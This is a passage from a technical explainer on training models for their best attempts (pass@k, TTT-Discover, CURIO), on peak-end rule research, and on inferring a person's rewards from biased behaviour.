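Training for the best of eight attempts lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.6 to 3.8 points and raised pass@8 by 3.6 to 10.5 points. This training is therefore a poor choice on these tasks for a developer who will run the model only once.

On harder tasks, training for the best of several attempts can also improve single attempts. Walder and Karkhanis also used the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that these models rarely solve. Ordinary training stalled, and Gemma solved 2% of the test puzzles in one attempt, compared with 26.7% after training for k = 8. During training, the ordinary version found at least one correct answer to 12% of the puzzles, while the k = 8 version did so for 84%. Training for k = 8 probably worked better because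 a model that keeps trying different answers finds more successes to learn from.

This also suggests starting with a high k and lowering it later. Walder and Karkhanis used k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterwards. The resulting model did as well as an ordinarily trained model on single attempts and better on every larger number of attempts.

The training k should be well below the number of samples, n, because when the two are equal there is only one group to learn from and the updates are noisier. Gemma reached a pass@16 of 44.8% in maths when an earlier method trained it directly for k = 16 with 16 samples, and 48.4% when PKPO trained it with k = 8. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least twice as many samples as k. In their experiments with small Qwen models, RSPO beat the method that gives every sample the group's highest reward, and tended to do best when the training k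 matched the number of attempts in the test.

MaxPO improved on PKPO by 5.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 2.4% with a small Llama model. These figures are for pass@256, averaged over five maths benchmarks, although training used k = 2. GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts.

### TTT-Discover

These estimators need at least k samples from the same policy, which is impractical when a search makes tens of thousands of attempts at one problem. TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul et al., January 2026) instead trains with the entropic objective, where a larger ω gives more weight to the highest rewards.

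A run has 50 rounds. In each one, the system picks eight earlier solutions, and the language model gpt-oss-120b makes 64 attempts to improve each of them. A program scores the 512 results, and the system updates the model once. An attempt with reward R gets the credit

exp(ωR) / average of exp(ωR) − 1

where the average is over the other attempts from the same starting solution. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original version.

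A fixed ω is hard to choose. Suppose four attempts early in the run receive rewards of 0, 0, 5 and 10, and four later ones receive 10, 10, 10.05 and 10.10. With ω = 2, the best early attempt gets over 99.99% of the exponential weight, so one lucky result dominates the update. The best late attempt gets only 28%, close to an equal share of 25%, so the model learns little from it.

TTT-Discover therefore sets ω separately for each starting solution, using a KL budget like the one described earlier for pessimistic planners. It raises ω until the KL divergence of the attempts' weights from equal weights reaches ln 2, the same divergence as dividing all the weight equally among half of the attempts. This gives ω = 0.32 for the early attempts and 32 for the late ones. In both cases the best attempt gets 78% of the weight, the second best 15% and the others 3% each.

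The budget cannot be reached if more than half of the attempts tie for the highest reward, as Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *CURIO*, which builds on TTT-Discover. A program that keeps raising ω until it reaches the budget would then never stop, so ω needs an upper limit.

The search also looks for maxima. TTT-Discover chooses starting solutions by a score based on PUCT, a rule from game-playing programs:

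score(s) = Q(s) + c × D × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + N(s))

Q(s) is the highest reward so far among the attempts that started from s, or the reward of s itself if no attempt has started there. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. N(s) counts how often the search has expanded s or its descendants, T counts all expansions, D is the range of rewards in the archive, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search to solutions it has rarely expanded.

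Game-playing programs normally use the average result for Q. If four attempts from one solution scored 5 each, and four from another scored 0, 0, 0 and 9, the first solution has the higher average (5 against 2.25) and the second has the higher maximum (9 against 5). The maximum makes sense here because the search can continue from the attempt that scored 9 and discard the other three.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with sampling 25,600 independent answers from the same model without training. On TriMul, the GPU programming task mentioned earlier, the best sampled program took 5,390 microseconds on an H100 chip, TTT-Discover's took 1,161, and the best human entry took 1,371. Independent sampling was more competitive on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the aim is to lower the upper bound on a constant. It reached 0.380906, beating the previous record of 0.380924, and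 TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. On a second inequality, TTT-Discover reached 0.959, short of the existing record of 0.961. Both methods made the same number of attempts, but TTT-Discover used more computation because it also trained the model.

### Separating the effects of training and search

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing or replacing them one at a time on TriMul, using 25,600 attempts each time. They timed these programs on an H100 with their own evaluator, so the full method's time differs slightly from the one above.

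| Training | Choice of starting solution | Best time (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| entropic, adaptive ω | PUCT | 1,203 |
| entropic, ω = 2 | PUCT | 1,484 |
| expected reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| none | PUCT | 2,061 |
| entropic, adaptive ω | usually the best so far, sometimes random | 1,329 |
| entropic, adaptive ω | always from scratch | 5,274 |
| expected reward | always from scratch | 5,329 |
| none | always from scratch | 5,352 |

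Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference, reducing the best time from 5,352 to 2,061 without any training. When attempts built on earlier solutions, training on expected reward helped only slightly, while the adaptive entropic objective reduced the time by another 39%. When every attempt started from scratch, the entropic objective made almost no difference, so a developer who adopts it without reusing earlier solutions is unlikely to see similar gains.

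The table has one result per configuration and no measure of how much repeated runs would vary, although the best of 25,600 attempts can depend on a single lucky program. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention that the run that usually started from the best solution so far found a lucky program early, which may account for part of its good result. They acknowledge that further tuning might improve the reduced versions. The comparison with ω = 2 does not show whether another fixed value, or a schedule designed for this task, would have worked as well as the adaptive rule.

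No configuration kept PUCT but replaced the maximum in Q with an average, so the table doesn't show how much the maximum contributes. No configuration used a max@k estimator either. All the results come from one programming task with a finely graded reward. TTT-Discover in its current form doesn't handle pass-or-fail rewards, which give no signal until the first success.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

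Picking the highest score also favours attempts that the scorer has overrated. Suppose 1% of attempts are wrong but pass the test. Then 2% of passing answers are wrong on a problem that the model solves half the time, compared with 91% on a problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts. More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is correct.

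Training for pass@k makes this worse because it gives the most weight to problems with few passing answers. For k = 8, the weight is 7.4 on the hard problem and 0.05 on the easy one, so the model learns most from the problem where nearly all the passing answers are wrong.

Graded scores bring back the overestimation that affects Q-learning. If 25,600 programs are equally fast and each timing has a random error of about 1%, the fastest measured time will be about 4% too low. A search that uses the maximum for Q may keep returning to the program with that time, whereas an average would dilute the error. Timing the best few programs again removes most of this bias if the final choice depends only on the new timings.

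The experiments offer indirect evidence of these difficulties. For a second GPU task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested their programs on three AMD machines of the same type. A different program was fastest on each machine, so a ranking from one machine was a poor guide to the others. None of the programs was significantly faster than the best human entry.

Another task was to remove measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells. Feng and colleagues excluded programs with a negative value on one of the two error measures, because these could be invalid yet score above the level meant for perfect denoising. A search that kept only the highest-scoring program could have selected one of them. TTT-Discover developed its valid program on one dataset, and part of the gain carried over to two others, where it scored 0.71 and 0.73, compared with 0.64 on both for the best existing method.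 Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the result, warned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights.

A solution can also score well but cause problems in practice. The fast TriMul programs store intermediate values at reduced precision. The competition organisers confirmed that the rules allow this, but warned that it could cause numerical instability in full workloads. The mathematical results are safer, because anyone can recompute the bound from the published construction.

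This evidence does not show how often a solution wins because of a scoring error. Takashiro and colleagues also say their estimator still needs testing with noisy rewards, among other conditions. Until then, a developer can limit the risk by checking the winner with a second scorer that was not used in the training or the search.

### Keeping the search varied

A model that learns mainly from its best attempts may stop trying anything else. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) measured this by the entropy of the types of solution a model proposes. Under the baseline method, entropy fell below 0.71 bits, less than the 1 bit of an even split between two types. A version that rewards uncertainty kept entropy between 1.1 and 1.7 bits and found better solutions to three of four problems. It also took 384 attempts to match TTT-Discover's result on a circle-packing problem. The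 paper compares this with 25,600 attempts for TTT-Discover, but that is the budget for a whole run, not the number TTT-Discover needed to reach the result.

CURIO keeps the entropic objective and the search, and adds a bonus for surprising choices. A second network learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change after each token (a word or part of a word). If the model picks a token other than its most likely one, it gets a bonus when the prediction error is larger than average and a penalty when it is smaller. The bonus shrinks to a tenth of its initial size during the run. The bonus affects only training, and the task's scorer still selects the winning attempt, so CURIO offers no extra protection against scoring errors.

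Feng and colleagues compared CURIO with TTT-Discover on six mathematical tasks, using Qwen models with 8, 14 and 235 billion parameters and averaging three runs per setting. CURIO did better on five tasks at every model size and tied on the sixth. The largest gain was in a search for 29 × 29 matrices of 1s and −1s with large determinants, where the largest model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928.

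Most of the other gains were small. On Erdős's problem, the smallest model's average bound improved from 0.380995 to 0.380932. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had already reported 0.380932 for TTT-Discover with a model of the same size, so the improvement is no larger than the difference between two reports of the same method. Feng and colleagues note that differences in averages alone do not establish statistical significance. They also chose the bonus size for most tasks using results on those same tasks, which favours CURIO. CURIO did worse than TTT-Discover on some tasks with the largest bonus they tried.

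CURIO's programs were more varied, but the measure of variety compares only their length, number of lines and characters, so two programs that use the same idea can count as different.

Other researchers have changed what they train and for how long. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to propose guidance, while a separate, fixed model writes the solutions. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one or two training steps worked best on code-generation tasks with detailed feedback, and that further training made the model concentrate too narrowly. It used standard GRPO and only 320 attempts, so the result does not show that TTT-Discover's 50 steps are too many. For a task with detailed feedback and a small budget, a developer should still try a short run before committing to a long one.

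## Deciding whether a person's focus on peaks is a preference or an error

TTT-Discover rewards the best attempt because one good solution is enough. When a person seems to care mostly about the best or worst moment of an experience, the reason is less clear. They may want a high peak, or they may want a good total but misjudge it. Before modelling such a person, an observer should check how strong the evidence is that people focus on peaks at all.

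### Memories of pain

Most of the evidence concerns how people judge an experience afterwards. According to the peak-end rule, they roughly average how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. They also tend to ignore how long it lasted (duration neglect).

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an early study in which people read lists of discomfort ratings, supposedly made by someone else every five minutes. They judged 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer list contains the same discomfort plus five more minutes of it.

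| Way of scoring discomfort | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| sum | 15 | 19 |
| highest rating | 8 | 8 |
| average | 5 | 4.75 |
| mean of highest and last rating | 8 | 6 |

Across all the lists, peak and end together explained 94% of the variation in judgements. Adding duration explained another 3%.

Kahneman's team then tested whether people would choose more pain over less. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds and then for 30 more while it warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found painful. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one. In a second experiment without continuous discomfort ratings, 24 of 37 did.

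Someone who wanted to minimise total pain would choose the shorter trial. Someone who cared only about the worst moment would be indifferent, because discomfort after 60 seconds was about the same in both trials (8.44 and 8.34 on a scale from 0 to 14). The milder ending seems to explain why most students chose the longer trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points during the extra half minute, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, 6 chose the shorter one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the influence of the end than of the peak.

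Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Pain at the worst and final moments predicted how patients judged the procedure, both immediately and a month later. Duration, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no significant effect. Doctors and nurses also neglected duration when they rated the patients' overall discomfort.

In a later trial, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor briefly left the tip of the instrument still before removing it, adding a period of milder discomfort. Patients who had the longer procedure rated it less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale. They were also more likely to return for another colonoscopy, as Armitage (2025) recounts in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*.

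*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from such research. Peak-end scores correlated with overall judgements at 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), while the effect of duration was close to zero. But the plain average of all moments predicted judgements about as well as the peak and end. An average also ignores duration, so the meta-analysis supports duration neglect more clearly than a special role for peaks. In an experiment with a demanding mental task, *Mental effort and discomfort* found that the average, the peak and the end each helped to predict remembered discomfort, while the total did not.

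The rule also seems to depend on how much time has passed and on the kind of experience. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the influence of peak and end weakened between three and seven weeks after the event. In three national samples, the duration-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they judged a whole day, and they largely ignored how the day ended.

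### The gift study behind the extremal model

Chan and colleagues cite a study of gifts by Do, Rupert and Wolford (2008), *Evaluations of pleasurable experiences*, as evidence for the extremal update. In one experiment, students received a DVD they had rated highly, one they had rated lower, or both. In another, children collecting sweets at Halloween received a chocolate bar, bubblegum, or both. People who received the better gift followed by the lesser one were less satisfied than those who received only the better one.

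This result does not support the idea that people focus only on peaks. The second gift leaves the peak unchanged, so a peak-seeker should have been equally satisfied with or without it. The study also provides little evidence about duration because, as Mah and Bernstein (2019) point out in *No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults*, receiving a gift hardly has a duration to neglect.

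They also doubted the result itself, since the Halloween experiment had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they ran three larger experiments with 988 people in total. The table shows the average satisfaction of the 560 people in the first experiment, on a seven-point scale. The last two columns show what two simple rules predict from the ratings of single sweets.

| Gift | Observed | Peak only | Mean of peak and end |
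|---|---|---|---|
| better sweet | 5.72 | 5.72 | 5.72 |
| lesser sweet | 4.53 | 4.53 | 4.53 |
| better, then lesser | 5.76 | 5.72 | 5.13 |
| lesser, then better | 5.59 | 5.72 | 5.72 |

The results favoured no peak-end effect by 12 to 1 in this experiment and by about 8 to 1 across all three. The result was least clear in an experiment with toys. Older children rated the better toy 6.04 on its own and 5.50 when a lesser toy followed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mah and Bernstein did not repeat the DVD experiment.

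The failed replication fits the extremal model better than the original study does, because adding a lesser sweet changed almost nothing. The support is still weak, because people rated their gift straight away, without eating it, and never had to choose between one sweet and two. A lollipop may also add too little to a chocolate bar to show up in a rating.

### Judging the past and choosing the future

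The extremal update describes a planner who knows which rewards lie ahead, whereas the peak-end rule describes how people judge past experiences. The update also has no term for the end, so the two can predict opposite preferences. The mean of peak and end is 4.5 for rewards of 9 then 0, and 9 for rewards of 0 then 9, so the peak-end rule favours the second path. An extremal person with α = 0.9 values the paths at 9 and 8.1, and so prefers the early peak.

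The update also uses the wrong moment for painful experiences. If pain is a negative reward, the maximum is the *mildest* moment, but the peak-end rule uses the worst one. With α = 1, the update values the short cold-water trial at about −8.4 and the long one at about −5.7, so it correctly predicts that most students would choose the long one. But it would predict the same choice if the milder half minute came first, whereas the peak-end rule would predict indifference.

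A planner that followed the peak-end rule would have to track the running maximum (or, for pain, the running minimum) and identify which reward will be last. Its score could be written as half the sum of the changes in that running value plus half the final reward.

Some evidence suggests that the order of events matters when people choose in advance. When offered several painful sessions over a week, most people prefer intensities of 5, 4, 3, 2 to 2, 3, 4, 5. Both sequences have the same total and worst moment, so neither the expected-sum objective nor a pure focus on peaks explains the preference. Discounting would favour the opposite order because it gives later pain less weight.

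The cold-water students also chose a future experience, but based the choice on their memories. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that they would have kept their hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. If so, people's choices depend on when they are asked, and a record of repeat visits or purchases may reflect memory more than planning. None of these studies shows people planning ahead for the single best moment and ignoring the rest.

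### Optimism about the future

Optimism bias concerns expectations, so it is closer to planning. In *Neural mechanisms mediating optimism bias*, Sharot, Riccardi and colleagues (2007) asked people in a brain scanner to recall past events and imagine future ones, such as winning an award or the end of a relationship. Participants felt that good future events were closer in time than bad ones. Two brain regions involved in emotion were more active when participants imagined good future events, and one of them was more active in people who scored higher on an optimism questionnaire. The study did not compare expectations with what later happened, so it cannot show how much people overrate their chances.

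Many other studies ask people whether their own risk of, say, a disease is above or below average. Most answer "below average", which looks optimistic, but Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argue that accurate people can produce the same result. Suppose 10 people in 100 will get the disease, and everyone knows whether they will. The average risk is 10%, so 90 people are 10 points below average and 10 are 90 points above it, and the differences cancel out. But if the 90 answer −1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and the other 10 answer +3, the maximum, the average answer is −0.6. The group looks optimistic although nobody is wrong. For a rare *good* event, the same arithmetic makes accurate people look pessimistic.

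In *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013), Shepperd, Klein and colleagues reply that this problem affects only some measures. Researchers can instead compare a person's forecast with their actual outcome or with an objective estimate of their risk. A second dispute concerns learning. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) found that people revise their estimates more after good news about their risks than after bad news. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) showed that the method can produce this pattern even in unbiased people, but Garrett and Sharot (2017) reported that the pattern persisted in further tests.

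The evidence that people are somewhat optimistic is therefore stronger than the evidence for how optimistic they are, and none of it justifies a particular value of ω. Optimism can still be tested by comparing many forecasts with how often the events occur, and an optimist who learns the true odds has a reason to change their mind. This test does not apply to someone who cares about the best moment of a holiday, because they have not made a forecast.

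### People who train machines

Developers often infer rewards from people's comparisons of short clips of a machine's behaviour. They usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. For example, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) models the worth of a whole run as an unweighted sum over its time steps.

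*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption with a simulated delivery van. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each ordinary step cost a dollar or two, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts and drove the van before comparing clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

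Their alternative to the sum is regret, which measures how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Without chance, it is

regret = V(start) − [ sum of rewards in the clip + V(end) ]

Suppose each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows the van moving from five steps away from its destination to three steps away, and another shows it moving from three steps away to five. The rewards in each clip sum to −2. The value of being five steps away is 46, and the value of being three steps away is 48. The first clip has a regret of 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0, and the second has a regret of 48 − (−2 + 46) = 4. A model based on regret predicts that people will prefer the first clip, while a model based on the sum predicts indifference.

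Regret predicted the participants' answers better than the sum did. Its average log loss per comparison was 0.57, versus 0.62 for the sum and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answers people gave, so both regret and the sum left much of their behaviour unexplained. Even when pairs of clips had the same difference in sums, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

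Knox and colleagues' result shows that attention to the end of a clip can be good planning, although they did not test a model based on peaks. The van's final position matters because it affects what can happen next, whereas the final seconds of a colonoscopy matter because they affect how the patient remembers it. An observer who saw only that people favour clips with good endings could mistake one reason for the other. The instructions may also matter, since Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either a decision's quality or its outcome.

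Corrections provide another kind of evidence. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The study compared the idea that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse before someone steps in with the idea that it first improves to a peak and then gets worse. The peak-end rule inspired the second idea. For each idea, the study trained a neural network to assign values to moments of the robot's behaviour, then used those values to infer where the person wanted the object to go and to predict when they would intervene.

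| What the network assumes | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the intervention (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| value falls steadily before the correction | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| value rises to a peak, then falls | 0.239 | 1.11 |
| corrected path is better than the planned one at each point | 0.073 | 1.18 |

These averages come from the runs used to choose the models' settings, but steady decline also did better than peak-and-drop in the final comparison, so the peak hypothesis gained no support on either task. The comparison put that hypothesis at a disadvantage, because the method had to guess where each peak was. The study also covered only the lead-up to a correction, so it did not test whether people judge a whole run by its peak.

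The way developers collect judgements can also give peaks extra influence. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) uses the peak-end rule to choose which parts of a recorded game players label with their emotions, and interpolates the rest. In a study with 25 people, this reduced mental effort without lowering label quality. But because the rule determines where people are asked to look, it could bias later tests that use these labels to find out whether peaks matter.

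### Two interpretations of the same choice

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses *spike* (9, 0, 0) over *steady* (4, 4, 4). If they value the peak, a helper should also choose spike, which gives them a peak of 9 instead of 4. If they value the sum and plan badly, the helper should choose steady, which gives them a sum of 12 instead of 9. Chan and colleagues adopt the second interpretation by definition, since they call a person irrational whenever the person's plan has a lower expected sum than the best plan.

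An unsure helper could weigh the possible losses. If p is the probability that the person values the peak, choosing spike gains 5 with probability p and loses 3 otherwise, so it is better when p is above 37.5%. This assumes that a point of peak is worth as much as a point of total. If a point of peak is worth twice as much, the threshold falls to 23%. The exchange rate cannot be inferred from the person's choices, because under each interpretation they care about only one of the two quantities.

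Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty is general. They describe a person by a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour, and a reward function. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Even if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation, several very different pairs would fit perfectly:

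- a flawless planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the person does;
- a planner that always does the worst thing, with the opposite reward;
- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere.

The person never makes a mistake under the first description. Under the second, everything they do is a mistake and a helper should do the opposite, and under the third, they want nothing.

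All three sound absurd, but preferring simpler explanations does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each absurd pair needs only that description and a few extra lines of code, such as "reward whatever this program does", so it is almost as simple as any fitting pair can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair is probably more complex because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

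In *Occam's Razor May Be Sufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo disputes the step about complexity. He compares the problem to separating the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe. Simplicity helps scientists find real laws, even though one could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty. Similarly, the shortest description of a person's behaviour might work by stating their goals and their biases. Absurd pairs of goals and biases would then take slightly longer to describe than the sensible pair. But a difference of a few lines of code is weak grounds for deciding what someone wants, and it can depend on the programming language.

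A more practical reply is to accept that assumptions are necessary and choose modest ones. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan. They either gave it some tasks with known rewards or assumed that people are close to optimal. Both approaches rule out the absurd pairs of planner and reward. The dollar amounts in the delivery task can likewise serve as known rewards, provided that participants adopted them as their goal.

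Knowing a person's rewards does not settle whether their focus on peaks is a preference or an error. Two observers can agree that the moments of spike are worth 9, 0 and 0 and still disagree about whether the person wants the highest of these numbers or their sum. Assuming an expected-sum planner does not settle the question either, because such a planner behaves exactly like a peak-seeker if it is rewarded only for improvements on the running maximum. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating people whose rewards they know. They note that an experimenter who misunderstands real people's biases may also misjudge their rewards.

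The obvious next step is to ask the person, but interpreting the answer also requires an assumption. Saying "I wish I had chosen steady" is itself behaviour, and it is evidence of a mistake only if the observer assumes that regret indicates one. That assumption seems reasonable, but regret is a judgement about the past, so the peak-end rule may distort it.

### Experienced and remembered utility

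*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes experienced utility (how good or bad each moment feels at the time) from remembered utility (how the person judges the episode afterwards). If experienced utility matters, a helper should add up the moments, so duration counts in full. A short bad ending can spoil a long good experience if the helper should go by remembered utility instead.

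The cold-water experiment is the strongest evidence for siding with experience. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more, and no student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. On average, students rated the longer trial as having caused less discomfort overall, which was false. Kahneman and colleagues therefore call choosing the longer trial a mistake. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but made little use of that knowledge, and one remarked that his choice did not seem to make much sense. A preference that someone gives up after considering facts they already know is a poor guide for a helper.

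On the other hand, the memory of an experience can last for years after the experience ends. Someone who pays for a holiday may want the memories more than the hours by the pool, without making any factual error. Memories also affect later decisions. The patients who had the longer colonoscopy returned more often, and repeated screening can detect disease early. This second argument holds even if memory doesn't matter for its own sake, since better health also improves later experience.

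In the medical case, few patients would agree in advance to extra pain whose only purpose is a better memory. Yet patients who had been through both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one, with the extra pain, and people usually consider first-hand experience better information than a description. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that there is a straightforward answer to which preference should count.

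Armitage argues that prolonging a procedure can benefit patients and save resources, but that doing so without telling them violates their autonomy. Telling them may weaken the effect, but nobody has tested by how much. He also rejects the defence that the extra pain is only a side effect, because the doctor uses it to improve the patient's memory of the procedure. An assistant that arranged a person's day to improve their memory of it, without telling them, would face the same objection.

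An assistant can avoid part of the conflict by looking for options that improve both the experience and the memory. Pain relief at the worst moment of a procedure lowers both total and peak pain, and Armitage suggests it may also improve the memory more than a gentler ending would. In the choice between spike and steady, neither option is best for both experience and memory. The assistant can then show the person all three rewards of each option, ask which they would choose for the future, and treat the answer as better evidence than their past choices.

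## Inferring rewards from behaviour with a matching model of the person

Once an observer has a model of how a person plans, it can use the person's choices as evidence about what they want. A matching model plans as the person does, with the same objective, biases and β. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer with such a model often learned more from a biased person than from a perfect planner.

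### The procedure

The observer works through four steps:

1. List the candidate reward functions and give each a prior probability.
2. For each candidate, calculate the Q-values of a person who has those rewards and plans in the assumed way.
3. Turn the Q-values into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, and multiply together the probabilities of the actions the person took.
4. Multiply each result by the candidate's prior probability, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

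The assumed objective enters only at step 2, where the observer uses the standard Bellman update for an expected-sum planner, the extremal update for an extremal person, and the update with distorted odds for an optimist.

Step 2 also takes the most computation, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every candidate. According to Rawat and Rust, each round of the standard update takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 2 actions and 10 states, that is about 200 operations. A person who tracks their running maximum needs a larger state. If the observer distinguishes 20 levels of the maximum, there are 200 states and up to 80,000 operations per round.

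The running maximum causes a second complication because the observer sees where the person has been but not what rewards they received there. The same path therefore implies a different running maximum under each candidate. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, address a similar problem for people who are still learning how their environment works. Their algorithm keeps one simulated learner per candidate and, after every path, updates each learner with the rewards its candidate assigns to that path. An observer of a max-reward person can similarly store one running maximum per candidate.

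### One choice, worked through

Suppose a person can have either a single reward b or three rewards of 1, and chooses b. The observer knows that β = 2 and thinks b is equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 4. The true value of b is 2, and the person follows the max-reward objective.

To a max-reward person, the options are worth b and 1, so they choose b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2(b − 1))). An expected-sum planner would compare b with 3. The two models lead to these posteriors:

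| b | Chance of choosing b, max-reward model | Posterior | Chance of choosing b, expected-sum model | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| **2 (true)** | 0.88 | **0.41** | 0.12 | **0.12** |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Log loss (the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the truth) is 0.89 for the matching model and 2.13 for the expected-sum model. An observer who ignored the choice and kept the prior would score 1.10. The expected-sum model does worse than this observer because someone who adds up rewards finds b attractive only if it is above 3.

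Even the matching model assigns slightly more probability to b = 4 than to b = 2, because a larger b makes the observed choice more likely. Observing more choices corrects this. If the person faces the same decision ten times and takes b nine times, the matching model assigns a probability of 0.94 to the true value, 2. The single refusal is strong evidence against 4, because someone with b = 4 would almost never refuse.

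A matching model can still have a high log loss after a single choice, as when this person takes the three 1s by mistake. That happens about 12% of the time, and the log loss is then 1.97. But averaged over all three values of b and both choices, the matching model's log loss is 0.82, and no other way of using the same choice can give a lower average.

### Using the estimate

A helper that serves an expected-sum planner can replace the uncertain rewards with their posterior averages and plan as usual, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use this in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* to carry a person's behaviour over to a new environment. They show that planning with the average of the possible rewards is the same as choosing the policy that does best on average across those rewards.

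The shortcut fails if the helper wants to give the person a high peak. After the single choice above, the average of b is 2.74. Suppose the helper must choose between a path that gives a reward of b and then 3, and a path that gives 3.2 once. With average rewards, the first path peaks at 3 and looks worse. But there is a 46% chance that b is 4, so the first path's expected peak is 0.54 × 3 + 0.46 × 4 = 3.46. The helper therefore has to score each path under every candidate and then average the scores, for the same reason that the naive max-reward update goes wrong when outcomes are random.

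### Experiments with known biases

Chan and colleagues applied the procedure to simulated people, using an observer who knew exactly how they planned. They generated 20 random MDPs with 10 states each and considered 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw paths of 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated the exact posterior. An observer who assigned equal probability to all 64 candidates would have a log loss of ln 64 ≈ 4.16.

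Chan and colleagues compared a baseline rational planner, which maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards without error, with planners that each had one alteration. These alterations included short-sightedness, random errors, the extremal update, optimism and the illusion of control. Another came from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which losses weigh more than equal gains.

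Every altered planner except the prospect-theory one gave a lower log loss than the rational planner at some setting, and optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the lowest. Unlike most of the other biases, the extremal planner does not become the rational planner at any value of α. Its curve therefore shows results for different kinds of unusual planner, not for a gradual departure from the expected-sum objective.

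Chan and colleagues got similar results on the slippery grid from the section on optimism, though they tried narrower ranges of settings there. Each of the grid's two prizes is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes 25 candidate reward functions. Holes and prizes both send the person back to the start.

A third experiment used a driving simulator. The driver wanted to merge into the right lane between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The unknown was the weight the driver gave to speed, which had four possible values. The only bias was short-sightedness, simulated by having the driver plan 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The first two rows of results below come from Bayesian inference, and the last two from a separate method that looks for the single best-fitting reward.

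| Result | Planning 3 steps ahead | Planning 5 steps ahead | Planning 7 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Reduction from the prior | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity to the true weights | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Score when driving by the inferred reward | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

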